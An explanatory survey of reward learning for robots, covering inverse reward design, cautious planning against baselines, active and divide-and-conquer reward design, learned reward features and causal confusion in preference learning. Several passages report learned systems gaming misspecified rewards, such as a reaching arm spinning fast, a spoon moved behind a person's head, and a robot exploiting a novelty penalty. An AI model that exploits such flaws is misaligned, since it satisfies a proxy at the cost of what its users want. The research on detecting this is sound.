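Unlike average planning, worst-case planning has the weakness of depending on where the engineer puts the zero of each feature. Suppose the coffee robot is unsure whether somebody wants the cup high or low, and considers weights of −1 and +2 on height. Motion G holds the cup 3 decimetres above the table, and motion H holds it 1 decimetre above. The engineer could instead measure height from a shelf 4 decimetres above the table, which would make the two heights −1 and −3.

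| | Height measured from table | Height measured from shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case for G | −3 | −2 |
| Worst case for H | −1 | −6 |
| Choice by worst case | H | G |
| Choice by average weight | G | G |

The motions and weights are the same in both columns, but the worst-case planner reverses its choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an extreme version in which the engineer shifts the features so that one option is zero on all of them. The robot then selects that option unless the alternative is better under every sampled set of weights.

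The effect also appears in robot-arm simulations. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018), a risk-averse arm reduced its totals on features with uncertain weights, while a risk-seeking arm increased them. Reducing a total is cautious only if zero is a safe value. Zero is unsafe when the feature is the cup's distance to the laptop, because the cup would then be on top of the laptop.

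The remedy is to compare each trajectory with a reference under the same weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references:

- **The starting state.** Every candidate gives this state a value of zero, so a robot that is very uncertain tends to stay where it is.
- **The training behaviour.** The average features from training count as zero, so an uncertain robot tries to behave as it would have in training.
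- **All other trajectories.** The robot scores a trajectory by how probable a noisily rational agent with those weights would be to choose it.

Using the training behaviour as the reference worked best in a preliminary comparison. The researchers thought this was because the training and test maps were similar, and they expected the best reference to depend on the situation. If the coffee robot kept the cup 1 decimetre above the table in training, the worst-case planner picks H whether the engineer measures from the table or from the shelf.

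A cautious planner's behaviour can depend on the baseline it measures its results against. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) gave a learner one demonstration in a small grid world. The demonstration crossed only white cells, which left the penalty for red cells unclear. A planner that maximised its worst results in absolute terms took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. A planner that maximised its worst results relative to the demonstrator's avoided red cells entirely.

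The planner must also decide whether to take the worst case once for a whole trajectory or separately at each step. Suppose a path crosses one cell each of two unfamiliar terrains, and the robot has sampled two sets of weights for them, (−10, +10) and (+10, −10). The path is worth 0 under both sets, so its worst case as a whole is 0. Taken step by step, the worst case is −10 for each cell, or −20 in total, which neither set of weights gives. The more pessimistic step-by-step method avoided lava more reliably in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because the robot samples only a limited number of weights. The step-by-step method works if each terrain is bad in some sampled set, whereas the whole-trajectory method needs a single set in which all of them are bad.

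### The cost of caution

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. Before the robot has any evidence, IRD treats gold and lava the same, because both are absent from training and the belief about each equals the prior.

How much this matters depends on the task. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that detects a strange object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets a new floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the vacuum cleaner has little reason to worry. They let the user set the balance with a number λ between 0 and 1, and the robot maximises

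λ · (average reward) + (1 − λ) · (average reward in the worst cases).

The user also decides what share of cases counts as the worst, such as 5 per cent. In the lava example, if the user chooses the worst third, only the case where lava has a weight of −10 counts. The straight route then scores 10λ − 14 and the detour scores −7, so the robot drives through the lava once λ exceeds 0.7. Brown and colleagues tested the method with beliefs from a prior and from demonstrations, and they named IRD as another possible source of beliefs. The method makes the trade-off explicit, but somebody still has to judge how dangerous the unknown might be.

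Too much caution can prevent a robot from doing its job. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) tested planners that either assumed the worst case or subtracted a penalty for uncertainty. With strict settings, robots that were still uncertain stayed close to their starting point and neglected the goal. Liampas adds that a large enough penalty could make a robot choose a certainly harmful action over a useful one whose reward is uncertain.

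### Asking the designer to compare rewards

The robot has less need for caution when the designer gives it more information. Active IRD, a method by Mindermann and colleagues, breaks reward design into a series of questions. In each question, the designer picks the best reward function from a small set, and the robot applies the IRD formula to the answer. The robot chooses the questions it expects to reduce its uncertainty most.

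"Active Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts her reward until the assistant picks the best flight in the training set, a $7 nonstop, and doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Ordinary IRD learns only that the $7 flight is best. Active IRD offers her two rewards that both ignore layovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither reward is what she wants, but by choosing the second she shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

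Comparisons between inferior options can therefore provide information that identifying the best option does not. With five possible proxies and a perfect designer, ordinary IRD has only five possible outcomes, one for each proxy she might name as best. Pairwise questions can establish her complete ranking, which is one of 120 possible orderings.

In the simulations, the learner had 20 features and chose among a million candidate rewards. The researchers reduced the number of candidates to 10,000 when they compared small questions with full IRD. Large sets of options gave more information at first, but small ones led to better performance in new environments after as few as five questions. The researchers also tested *feature queries*, in which the designer sets the weights of one or a few features while the others stay fixed. Answers about simple weighted sums were enough to learn a true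 reward that included hundreds of interactions between features, as long as the candidate rewards also included those interactions.

A program answered all the questions using the same noisily rational model as the inference, so the experiments do not show whether people can answer such questions well. Mindermann and colleagues also state that their method cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. For example, rewards that differ only on lava lead to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so no question about that map can distinguish them.

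### Designing for one environment at a time

More environments can supply the missing evidence, but it is harder to write one reward that works in all of them. Changing a weight to fix the robot's behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment. The robot applies the IRD formula to each reward and multiplies the results to get a single belief about the true reward.

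The researchers tested this with people recruited online. Thirty worked on grid worlds, and 60 worked on a simulated robot arm that moved near a person and a vase. Participants adjusted sliders for the weights until the robot followed a path the researchers showed them. Compared with writing one reward for all environments, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time on average and lost 69.8 per cent less true reward in new environments. In the grid worlds, participants' average rating for speed and ease of use rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

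One comparison in the grid-world study tested IRD with rewards that people wrote. When participants wrote a single reward for all the environments, the robot did better in new ones if it treated that reward as evidence of what they wanted than if it optimised the reward literally. It did better still when participants wrote a separate reward for each environment. But participants had a slider for every relevant feature and could see the correct path, so the study did not test what happens when a designer forgets something.

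Follow-up experiments varied how many of five terrains appeared in each environment. Separate rewards had the clearest advantage when each environment had three or four terrains, and little or none when it had two or all five. With all five, the designer has to balance every weight each time, so dividing the work saves no effort. With only two, the trade-off is easy with either method.

Ratner and colleagues plan with the average weights, so they give up the caution that protects a robot from lava. If a terrain appears in none of the environments, the prior over its weight doesn't change, and the robot plans as if the terrain had the prior's average weight.

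### Letting the robot propose the environments

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot looks for environments where the current reward may be wrong. The designer writes a reward, and the robot uses IRD to update its belief about the true reward. The robot then samples possible environments at random and picks the one where it expects the designer's next reward to be most informative. The designer revises the reward to work in that environment, and the cycle repeats.

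They tested this way of choosing environments on a simulated car that merges into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward had six features, including speed, control effort and closeness to other vehicles. With simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than picking environments at random or picking the most crowded ones. Fourteen robotics experts then designed rewards over four rounds. Their rewards caused the fewest violations of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road, when the robot used this method to choose the environments.

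The robot often proposed scenes where the car broke no rule but still drove badly, such as by narrowly avoiding a collision. A test that only counted violations would have missed these. All the participants came from the researchers' own institution, and the rules covered only part of good driving.

This approach can expose a missing feature. If the robot proposes a scene in which no setting of the weights produces acceptable behaviour, the designer has a reason to add one. He and Dragan describe how the robot then updates its belief. It measures the new feature along the behaviour that each earlier reward produced and recalculates its belief with the extra weight included, so the earlier rewards also count as evidence about the new feature. If an engineer adds a laptop feature, for example, then of the earlier scenes, only those with a laptop help to determine its weight.

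The car experiments kept the same six features throughout, so they did not test this step. The robot can also only propose environments that its simulator can generate. He and Dragan warn that if deployment differs drastically from these environments, the robot may fail in ways nobody anticipated.

Liampas applied active IRD to successive batches of environments and introduced new features in each. In simulation, the learner needed about 40 belief updates to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start. But the reward always had a weight for each "new" feature, whose value was zero in the earlier batches. The experiment therefore tested known features that vary for the first time, as in the Lavaland condition with a lava indicator.

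### Learned and nonlinear features

IRD does not require simple weighted sums, as the interactions in active IRD show. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) takes a related approach that does not start from a designer's proxy. It trains several reward models on the same data and plans a policy that is robust to disagreement among them. In a driving task with road obstacles that were absent from the training environment, the more robust policies drove more slowly and hit obstacles less often, while policies that used the average reward almost always drove at full speed. The robust policies were cautious because some of the models had learned from crashes in the ditch that crashes are bad, and generalized this to crashes on the road. If none of the models had generalized this way, they would not have disagreed, and the method would not have made the robot careful.

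Little work since 2025 has directly extended IRD to learned features. Recent papers that start from a proxy reward mostly replace IRD's inference with other methods. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses a hand-written weighted sum as a prior reward and learns a correction from people's preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens learning updates where the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward, so it applies caution during training rather than during planning.

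Other recent methods keep the linear reward and ask people about the weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) first helps the designer choose reward terms, then narrows down the weights with preference questions. It relies on the reward being linear, so that each answer rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary. *Asking Smarter Questions* directs questions at features that demonstrations leave uncertain, much as active IRD directs them at uncertain parts of the reward, but it assumes a set of candidate features already exists.

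IRD would be hard to extend to learning features because a proxy reward provides little evidence about them. The inference depends only on the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, and many feature sets could account for the same behaviour. A training environment without lava has no examples from which to learn a lava feature. Those examples have to come from richer data, such as demonstrations or comparisons in which the missing quantity varies.

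## Learning features and weights together

When the missing quantity varies in the data, a learner can try to learn the features and weights together. In the coffee task, it would have to find a function that measures closeness to the laptop and a weight for how much that closeness matters. Researchers have tried this since 2007, first by combining simple features into more complex ones and later with neural networks. It is difficult because many pairs of features and weights fit the same data.

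### Why many answers fit

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose the reward is 4 × distance − 2 × height. This equals 1 × (distance + height) + 3 × (distance − height), so a learner could find either pair of features. In general, any invertible matrix M turns the features φ and weights w into new features Mφ and new weights (Mᵀ)⁻¹w that give every state the same reward. The learner could even use the whole reward as its only feature, with a weight of 1. All these versions lead to the same behaviour, so the data cannot distinguish between them. Learning recognisable features therefore requires an added preference, such as for few or simple features.

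Ambiguity is harmful when rewards agree on the data but differ elsewhere. Suppose the table has 100 squares and a feature can mark any set of them. If the motions in the comparisons cross only 40 squares, the person's answers give no information about the other 60. For any feature that fits the answers, changing the marks on those 60 squares gives 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, features that fit equally well. If an engineer supplies the correct laptop feature, only its weight has to be learned.

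Demonstrations rule out more features than comparisons do, but they can still be ambiguous. Bobu and colleagues point out that someone who carries a cup around a laptop may also keep it upright and follow a curve, and a flexible learner could take either as the goal.

### Building features from simpler ones

The earliest methods combined measurements that an engineer had already supplied. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2007), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, taught robots to plan routes from paths that people had drawn or driven. Their method, MMPBoost, uses costs, which are negative rewards, and repeats four steps:

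1. Fit weights to the current features and find the cheapest path on each training map. The planner gets a discount on squares the person did not use, so the person's path has to win by a margin.
2. Label the squares on the planner's path as too cheap and the squares on the person's path as too expensive.
3. Train a small decision tree to tell the two groups apart using the base features.
4. Apply the tree to every square of every map and add its output as a new feature.

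In one test, the base features were a greyscale aerial image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. The best weighted sum of these gave nearly every square the same high cost, so the planner chose almost straight paths. The first feature that MMPBoost learned mostly detected roads, and MMPBoost's paths came much closer to the ones people had drawn. MMPBoost also beat a weighted sum that included extra features engineered for these images.

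In another test, an experienced operator drove a large robot over several kilometres of rough ground. Engineers had already spent weeks tuning a cost function for this robot. MMPBoost started with their features, added its own, and after a few rounds matched the operator's paths better than the engineers' cost function. The engineers still had to choose the base features, such as the slope of the ground and the density of laser readings at different heights.

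*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents FIRL, a method that builds features as logical combinations of basic yes-or-no features. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), FIRL begins with no features and estimates a reward from the demonstrations. It then builds the smallest regression tree that makes this reward consistent with the demonstrated behaviour, turns the tree's branches into new features, and repeats the process with the enlarged set.

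For the coffee robot, a tree might first test whether the cup is within 30 centimetres of the laptop and, if so, whether the cup is full. The branch where both are true is the feature "near the laptop and full". This handles the case where distance matters only when the cup is full, provided the engineer has supplied distance and fullness as basic features.

Levine and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. The table gives the results for imitating one expert driver, whose habits included not speeding in the right-hand lane.

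| Method | Wrong predictions | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, started with one relevant feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost, started with all features | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Weighted sum without learned features | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

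MMPBoost did no better than the weighted sum it was meant to improve. It cannot discard irrelevant features, and each of its trees learns from only two paths per map, whereas FIRL uses every state. Starting MMPBoost with a single relevant feature corrected the car's average speed, but the car still sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, an error that the average alone would not show.

### Inferring features and weights as one belief

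Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the features as unknown quantities to infer, just like the weights. For demonstrations D, their learner's belief is

P(Φ, w | D) ∝ P(D | Φ, w) · P(w) · P(Φ).

The first factor models the expert as noisily rational. The last is a prior over feature sets that makes large sets improbable, which resolves some of the ambiguity. Each feature is again a conjunction of basic features, any of which the learner can negate, as in "near red and not near blue". The number of features is not fixed in advance. A sampling algorithm repeatedly proposes small changes, such as adding a basic feature to a conjunction or changing a weight, and tends to keep those that make the features and weights more probable.

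Choi and Kim tested this on a grid with coloured objects. The true reward was 1 near both a first and a second colour, −2 near the first but not the second, and 0 elsewhere. FIRL produced 21 features, while the new method produced four. Two of the four exactly matched the two conditions in the true reward. The other two involved a third colour that had no effect on the reward, so even this short, readable set included an accidental correlation. The learned penalty for being near the first colour but not the second was about 18.8 when the third colour was nearby and 11.0 when it was not.

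They also predicted the routes of 10 San Francisco taxis on 500 trips. The share of distance predicted correctly was 32.9 per cent with the shortest path, 42.8 per cent with the method of Ziebart and colleagues, and 46.9 per cent with a Bayesian method that used the basic features unchanged. Learning conjunctions of those features raised it to 48.7 per cent. Most of the improvement over the shortest path therefore came from fitting weights, and learning features added less than two percentage points.

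One learned feature penalised most turns on highways but exempted gentle right turns, which drivers use to take an exit ramp. Choi and Kim had to supply the basic features, which were the road's type, speed limit and number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and the angle of the turn. Like the 22 counts for Pittsburgh's taxis, these features don't include the time of day.

### Rewards from raw states

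Conjunctions express some quantities poorly, such as counts. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed this on a grid where every square is red or blue. The reward of a square is positive if exactly four squares in the 3-by-3 block around it are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. They calculated that a model would need 512 conjunctions, one for each way of colouring the nine squares. Choi and Kim's method did poorly on this task, while a neural network learned the reward accurately.

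Their method, deep IRL, replaces the weighted sum with a network g that has adjustable parameters θ. It compares how often the demonstrations visit each state, μ_D, with how often the current policy would visit it, E[μ]. The gradient for training the network is

(μ_D − E[μ]) · ∂g/∂θ.

If the demonstrations visit a state more often than the policy does, training raises the reward of that state and of others that the network represents similarly. Ziebart and colleagues' method is the special case where the network has a single linear output, so θ is the list of weights.

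In most of the experiments, the network still received features that the researchers had designed. In the last one, it received only the location of each object and had to learn spatial features, such as the distance to an object. It needed more demonstrations than the network with designed features, but its performance approached that network's as the number of demonstrations grew. It could not have done better, because the researchers had defined the true reward using the designed features. Such benchmarks favour hand-designed features, since the designer already knows which ones are correct.

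Deep IRL also needed some design by hand. Learning spatial features required a world laid out as a regular grid. Computer programs supplied the demonstrations, and 30 per cent of the actions were random, so the experiments do not show how many demonstrations a person would have to give.

### Selecting from a list of candidates

Recent methods avoid both hand-picked features and large networks by generating a long list of simple formulas and keeping a few. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses every state variable and every product of two variables, including squares, as candidates. With d variables, there are d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, or 14 for a state with four variables. A policy that matches the expert's average on every candidate also matches the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits.

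To choose among the candidates, the researchers use the noisily rational model, in which the logarithm of a trajectory's probability rises with its reward. They estimate how probable each demonstration is from how common its states are in the data, then keep the features that correlate best with this estimate. Ordinary IRL then fits the weights. The table shows the true reward that the resulting policies earned on three simulated control tasks:

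| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Picked by hand | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| Selected automatically | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| *Benchmark agent trained on the true reward* | −157 | 500 | −74 |

The hand-picked features failed on Acrobot even though the researchers revised them several times. Using all the candidate features failed on CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers suspect that noise or accidental correlations caused the CartPole failure.

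The selection method may discard a feature that matters to experts if they all behave alike. If every demonstration keeps the cup exactly 40 centimetres from the laptop, the distance never varies, so it cannot correlate with anything. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version of the method that adds poor trajectories and labels them as improbable. The aim was to reduce overfitting, but the change also helps when experts behave alike, because the poor trajectories may come closer to the laptop and so make the distance vary.

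The later version also includes products of three variables. On four simulated walking and running robots, it selected between 10 and 20 features, and its policies earned more true reward than those from hand-made features or from two methods that learn the reward with a neural network. On the two-legged walker, its policy earned 3,108, compared with 1,233 for the hand-made features, 1,856 for the better neural-network method, and 4,242 for the expert. The demonstrations again came from trained agents, and the researchers did not test it on images or real robots. The method still could not learn a preference that depends on something outside the list of state variables.

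### A learned feature for each driver

Most of these methods were tested on simulated experts with a known reward. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that instead learns from people's choices and keeps the hand-coded features alongside a learned one.

They were responding to a puzzling result in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had people compare motions of a simulated car, and chose each question to rule out as many candidate weights as possible. The reward functions learned from different participants were similar, and the best trajectories under them were almost indistinguishable. Either the participants all wanted the same driving style or the hand-coded features could not express their differences.

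The features in this kind of study make the second explanation plausible. Katz and colleagues used four of them, and required all the weights to be zero or positive:

| Hand-coded feature | How it scores the car | Related network input |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane | Highest at the centre of a lane | Sideways position |
| Keeping speed | −(speed − 1)² | Speed |
| Heading | Sine of the heading, highest when driving straight ahead | Heading |
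| Collision avoidance | −exp[−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)], where Δx and Δy are the gaps to the other car | Distance to the other car |

Most sensible weights on these features favour a car that drives straight ahead at full speed without hitting anything. The collision feature has the same value whether the car is ahead of the other car or the same distance behind it, so it cannot capture a preference for overtaking over hanging back.

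Katz and colleagues added a fifth feature, which a small neural network computes from the four inputs in the last column. The reward at each moment is

r(x) = w_hc · φ_hc(x) + w_nn · φ_nn(x),

where φ_hc holds the four hand-coded features and φ_nn is the learned one. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units, and its output stays between −1 and 1 so that it has a similar scale to the other features.

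#### How the study worked

Fifteen people with driving licences each answered 100 questions that the program chose for them. In every question, another car moved from the right-hand lane into the middle one, and the participant picked the better of two trajectories for their own car. To create each pair, the program found two sets of weights that were both probable and far apart, and showed the best trajectory for each. The researchers had considered choosing the most informative pair of trajectories, but participants could then have had to choose between crashing repeatedly and driving off the road backwards.

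For each driver, the researchers trained 40 networks on the first 70 answers and kept the five that did best on the other 30. Every driver also answered the same 75 test questions.

Training adjusts the network and the weights so that the model gives a high probability to the driver's answers. If P_n is the probability that the driver picks trajectory A in question n, and z_n is 1 if they picked A and 0 if they picked B, the standard cross-entropy loss is

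L = −(1/N) Σ [z_n log P_n + (1 − z_n) log(1 − P_n)].

The formula in the paper has a sign error. With the sign corrected, a model that gives A a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if the driver picks A and 2.30 if the driver picks B, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

#### What the learned feature added

The extra feature improved test accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2 and 21 per cent. The exception was driver 3, whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best. With 75 test questions, the smallest gain is only one or two more correct predictions. But if gains and losses were equally likely, at least 14 of the 15 drivers would improve in only about one in 2,000 studies.

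With the hand-coded features alone, the best trajectories were again almost identical for all drivers except one, who had often chosen to go backwards. With the learned feature, the trajectories differed from driver to driver. All of them stayed on the road and avoided collisions except the one for driver 3, for whom training had not worked.

The learned feature for driver 1 was highest just to the left of the other car, which Katz and colleagues interpret as a wish to keep up with traffic. It also dropped sharply when the car turned slightly away from straight ahead, whereas the hand-coded heading feature is still 0.87 out of 1 for a car pointing 30 degrees off course.

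These results are stronger evidence that the hand-coded formulas were wrong than that they left something out. The network's inputs measure the same four quantities as the hand-coded features, so it could change how each quantity counts and how they combine, but it could not add a new one. For example, it received only the distance to the other car, so it could not tell whether the driver was ahead or behind. With an added input based on the gap along the road and the difference in speed, driver 1's feature was higher ahead of the other car than behind it. The extra input did not have the same effect for every driver.

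The different trajectories are weaker evidence that the model captured each driver's style. The network has about 600 adjustable numbers and learned from 70 answers, so some of the variation could come from overfitting. Katz and colleagues did not show the drivers their own best trajectories or check whether one driver's feature predicted another driver's answers less well.

The choice of questions also limited the result. The program used the hand-coded features to generate both the training and test questions. If the trajectories in those questions differed little in, for example, how abruptly the car changed lanes, the program could learn little about that preference from the answers, and the test could not reveal the gap. Katz and colleagues proposed updating the learned feature while the questions continue, and pooling drivers' answers to learn a common feature. Developers of AI assistants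 have since applied pooling to large groups of users.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

A learner that predicts choices well can still behave badly, because it can mistake something that merely accompanies good behaviour for what the person wants. This error is called *causal confusion*. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon, or scratches a person's itch. For each task, they generated 52,326 comparisons from a known reward, trained a network to predict them, and then trained a robot on the network's reward.

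| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing robot above one that had learned from the true reward, so poor training of the robots did not cause the failures. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun quickly because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data.

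The feeding task shows how a nearly perfect predictor can fail. In most of the training motions, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's, instead of a smaller distance between them. With the mouth at 0, the learned reward and the correct one both score a spoon at 0.1 higher than a spoon at 0.3. But the learned reward gives an even higher score to a spoon at −0.2, behind the person's head. Few test comparisons included such positions, so testing did not reveal the error. The robot encountered the error because it searched for whatever scored highest.

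Tien and colleagues then tested what made the problem worse. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds improved performance almost in proportion to the number removed. This did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the robot needs. Larger networks did not reliably help. Noisy answers made the robots perform much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. Some models with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent.

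In a separate feeding experiment, hiding the food from the reward model cut success from 97 to 4 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot that trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food. The robot could therefore do the task without that information, but the reward model needed it to capture what the person wanted.

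More data did not solve the scratching task either. A successful scratch depends on the contact's position, its distance from the previous contact and its force. The network had all of these inputs but did not learn how they combine. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a single feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully, but they had to define that feature by hand.

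#### Attempts to reduce the confusion

Tien and colleagues tried to fix the problem by penalising the robot for entering situations unlike those in the training data, but performance became even worse because the robot found ways to exploit the penalty. They saw more promise in methods where the robot keeps asking questions as it learns.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tested a method of this kind on six small grid tasks with built-in false clues. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so still water and reaching the goal occur together in the data. A learner that confuses the two will reward an agent for standing still anywhere.

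The IMPEC method sorts trajectories from best to worst. It picks the trajectory whose rank would be most informative, then asks the person to compare it with a few others to find its place in the list. If the answers are consistent, placing a trajectory in a list of 100 takes about seven questions and establishes how it compares with all 100. The extra comparisons may include some where the false clue and the true goal lead to different choices.

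Agents earned an average of 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with ordinary preference learning in the version with lava. IMPEC had the highest average on five of the six tasks, and every method did poorly on the other. The statistical evidence is modest, with only five runs per method, and the simulated answers contained little noise. Two other ways of choosing questions, including the one from Sadigh and colleagues, often did no better than ordinary preference learning. Sadigh and colleagues' method was designed for weighted sums of known features and may not expose a false clue inside a network.

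### Designed features against learned ones

Fully learned rewards generally need more data. Programs can generate 50,000 comparisons in simulation, which is more than any robot's owner will answer. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues (2020) describe a choice between highly structured rewards and flexible ones that need a tremendous amount of data. They propose an intermediate option, a smooth nonlinear function fitted with carefully chosen comparisons, but Katz and colleagues note that its inputs are still hand-designed features.

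The evidence on generalization is more mixed. A feature such as "near the laptop" means the same thing in every kitchen, and Levine and colleagues note that a reward built from their features can be used in any new environment where the basic features are defined. A network may instead learn something true only of the training kitchen. But a hand-designed feature's flaws also carry over to new environments. A reward that uses the sine of the heading will let a car drift off course on every road, however much data is used to learn the weights.

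Comparisons between hand-designed and learned features also depend on who chose the hand-designed ones. Wulfmeier and colleagues' designed features were perfect because the true reward used them. Researchers who were proposing an alternative picked the features that failed on Acrobot. Ratliff and colleagues' comparison is more realistic because other engineers had spent weeks tuning the system for actual use. The best result in that comparison came from adding learned features to the engineers' own.

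Short reward formulas are easier to read and adjust. The reward that Baimukashev and colleagues learned for a running robot fits on three lines, and its largest terms include the robot's forward speed. Doubling the coefficients on forward speed raised the robot's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving them lowered it to 0.09. Such a change would be hard to make in a network with hundreds of parameters. However, some of the formula's terms, such as one state variable multiplied by the square of another, are hard to interpret even though they are easy to read.

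A decision tree is another readable option. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses simple rules to divide states into regions and gives each region one reward. It spreads each trajectory's estimated total reward evenly over its steps, then averages the values of the steps that fall in each region. Suppose two flights have 10 steps each and totals of 20 and 5, so their steps are worth 2 and 0.5. If the first spends six steps in a region and the second spends two, the region's reward is (6 × 2 + 2 × 0.5)/8, or about 1.6. A region can therefore get a high reward just because good flights happen to pass through it. An engineer can see that reward in the tree and question it, but the tree alone does not show whether being in the region makes a flight better.

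Bobu and colleagues attribute these difficulties to the data. People give demonstrations to show how to do a task, not to explain its features, so a learner needs many varied examples to infer both the features and their weights from the same demonstrations. The researchers propose that the person first teach each feature directly through feature traces, then give a few demonstrations or corrections to set the weights.

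## Asking people about the features

Bobu and colleagues propose teaching features separately from their weights, which also provides evidence that demonstrations lack. Someone teaching the feature "closeness to a laptop" can start with the cup right above the keyboard, a bad state that a good demonstration would avoid. They can also compare individual states on that one feature, while a demonstration is evidence only about the total reward of a whole motion.

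Some methods of this kind ask about features the robot already has, and others let a person add new ones.

### Asking for the reason behind a choice

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a second question to each comparison. After the person picks one of two trajectories, the robot asks which feature was most responsible for the choice, and the person names one from the robot's list. The learner assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributed most to the difference in reward:

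P(f) ∝ exp(β_f |w_f ΔΦ_f|).

Here ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two totals for feature f, and β_f sets how reliably people name the right feature. One formula in the paper omits the absolute value around the weight, which would imply that people are unlikely to name a feature they want less of. The version above matches the one the researchers used to estimate β_f.

In the coffee example, going from motion A to motion B changes the laptop's contribution to the reward by 1.2 and the height's by 0.4, and leaves the other two unchanged. With β_f = 1, the model predicts that the person names the laptop with probability 0.49. If the laptop had zero weight, the probability would be 0.22. After the person picked B, the learner that considered only these two possibilities was 63 per cent sure that the laptop mattered. If the person also names the laptop, the learner becomes 79 per cent sure.

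Basu and colleagues simulated drivers with seven features, including speed, position in the lane and distance to other cars. The feature questions made the learned rewards more accurate for the same number of comparisons, even when the simulated answers were noisy. In a pilot study, real people also compared trajectories more consistently when the robot asked for reasons, with an estimated β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. This may be because the program then chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

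The learner also did better when simulated users could answer "I don't know" if several features contributed about equally. For one true reward, the probability it assigned to the correct weights after 40 questions rose from 0.012 to 0.016. But that probability fell to 0.003 if the learner also considered the possibility of this answer when choosing questions. The researchers suspect that their rule for choosing questions works badly with this model of the user.

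In the main study, 10 students answered 20 questions of each type, and the program learned one reward from each set. The students then saw the best trajectories under both rewards in 10 new scenes, and 74 per cent of the time they preferred the trajectory from the reward learned with feature questions. But each feature question required two answers, so that method took more effort for the same number of comparisons.

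Feature questions improve the weights but cannot supply a missing feature. If the robot has no laptop feature, someone who picks B because of the laptop may name height as the closest available reason. Since B is the higher motion, the learner then becomes more confident that the person wants the cup high, when they actually want it low.

### Learning from what people leave out

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses the features that a person does not mention. Someone who prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape implies that weight did not matter. The learner therefore swaps the weights of the two mushrooms and adds the result as a new comparison with the same answer. It does this for every combination of unmentioned features, so an answer with m unmentioned features produces up to 2ᵐ − 1 extra comparisons.

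Suppose the person picks coffee motion B over A and mentions only the laptop. B is 0.3 better on laptop distance and 0.2 higher above the table. The swapped comparison keeps the 0.3 difference but makes B 0.2 lower. Together, the two comparisons support a positive weight on laptop distance and a weight near zero on height. Without the swap, the learner would raise both weights, as it did when a person pushed the arm from A to B.

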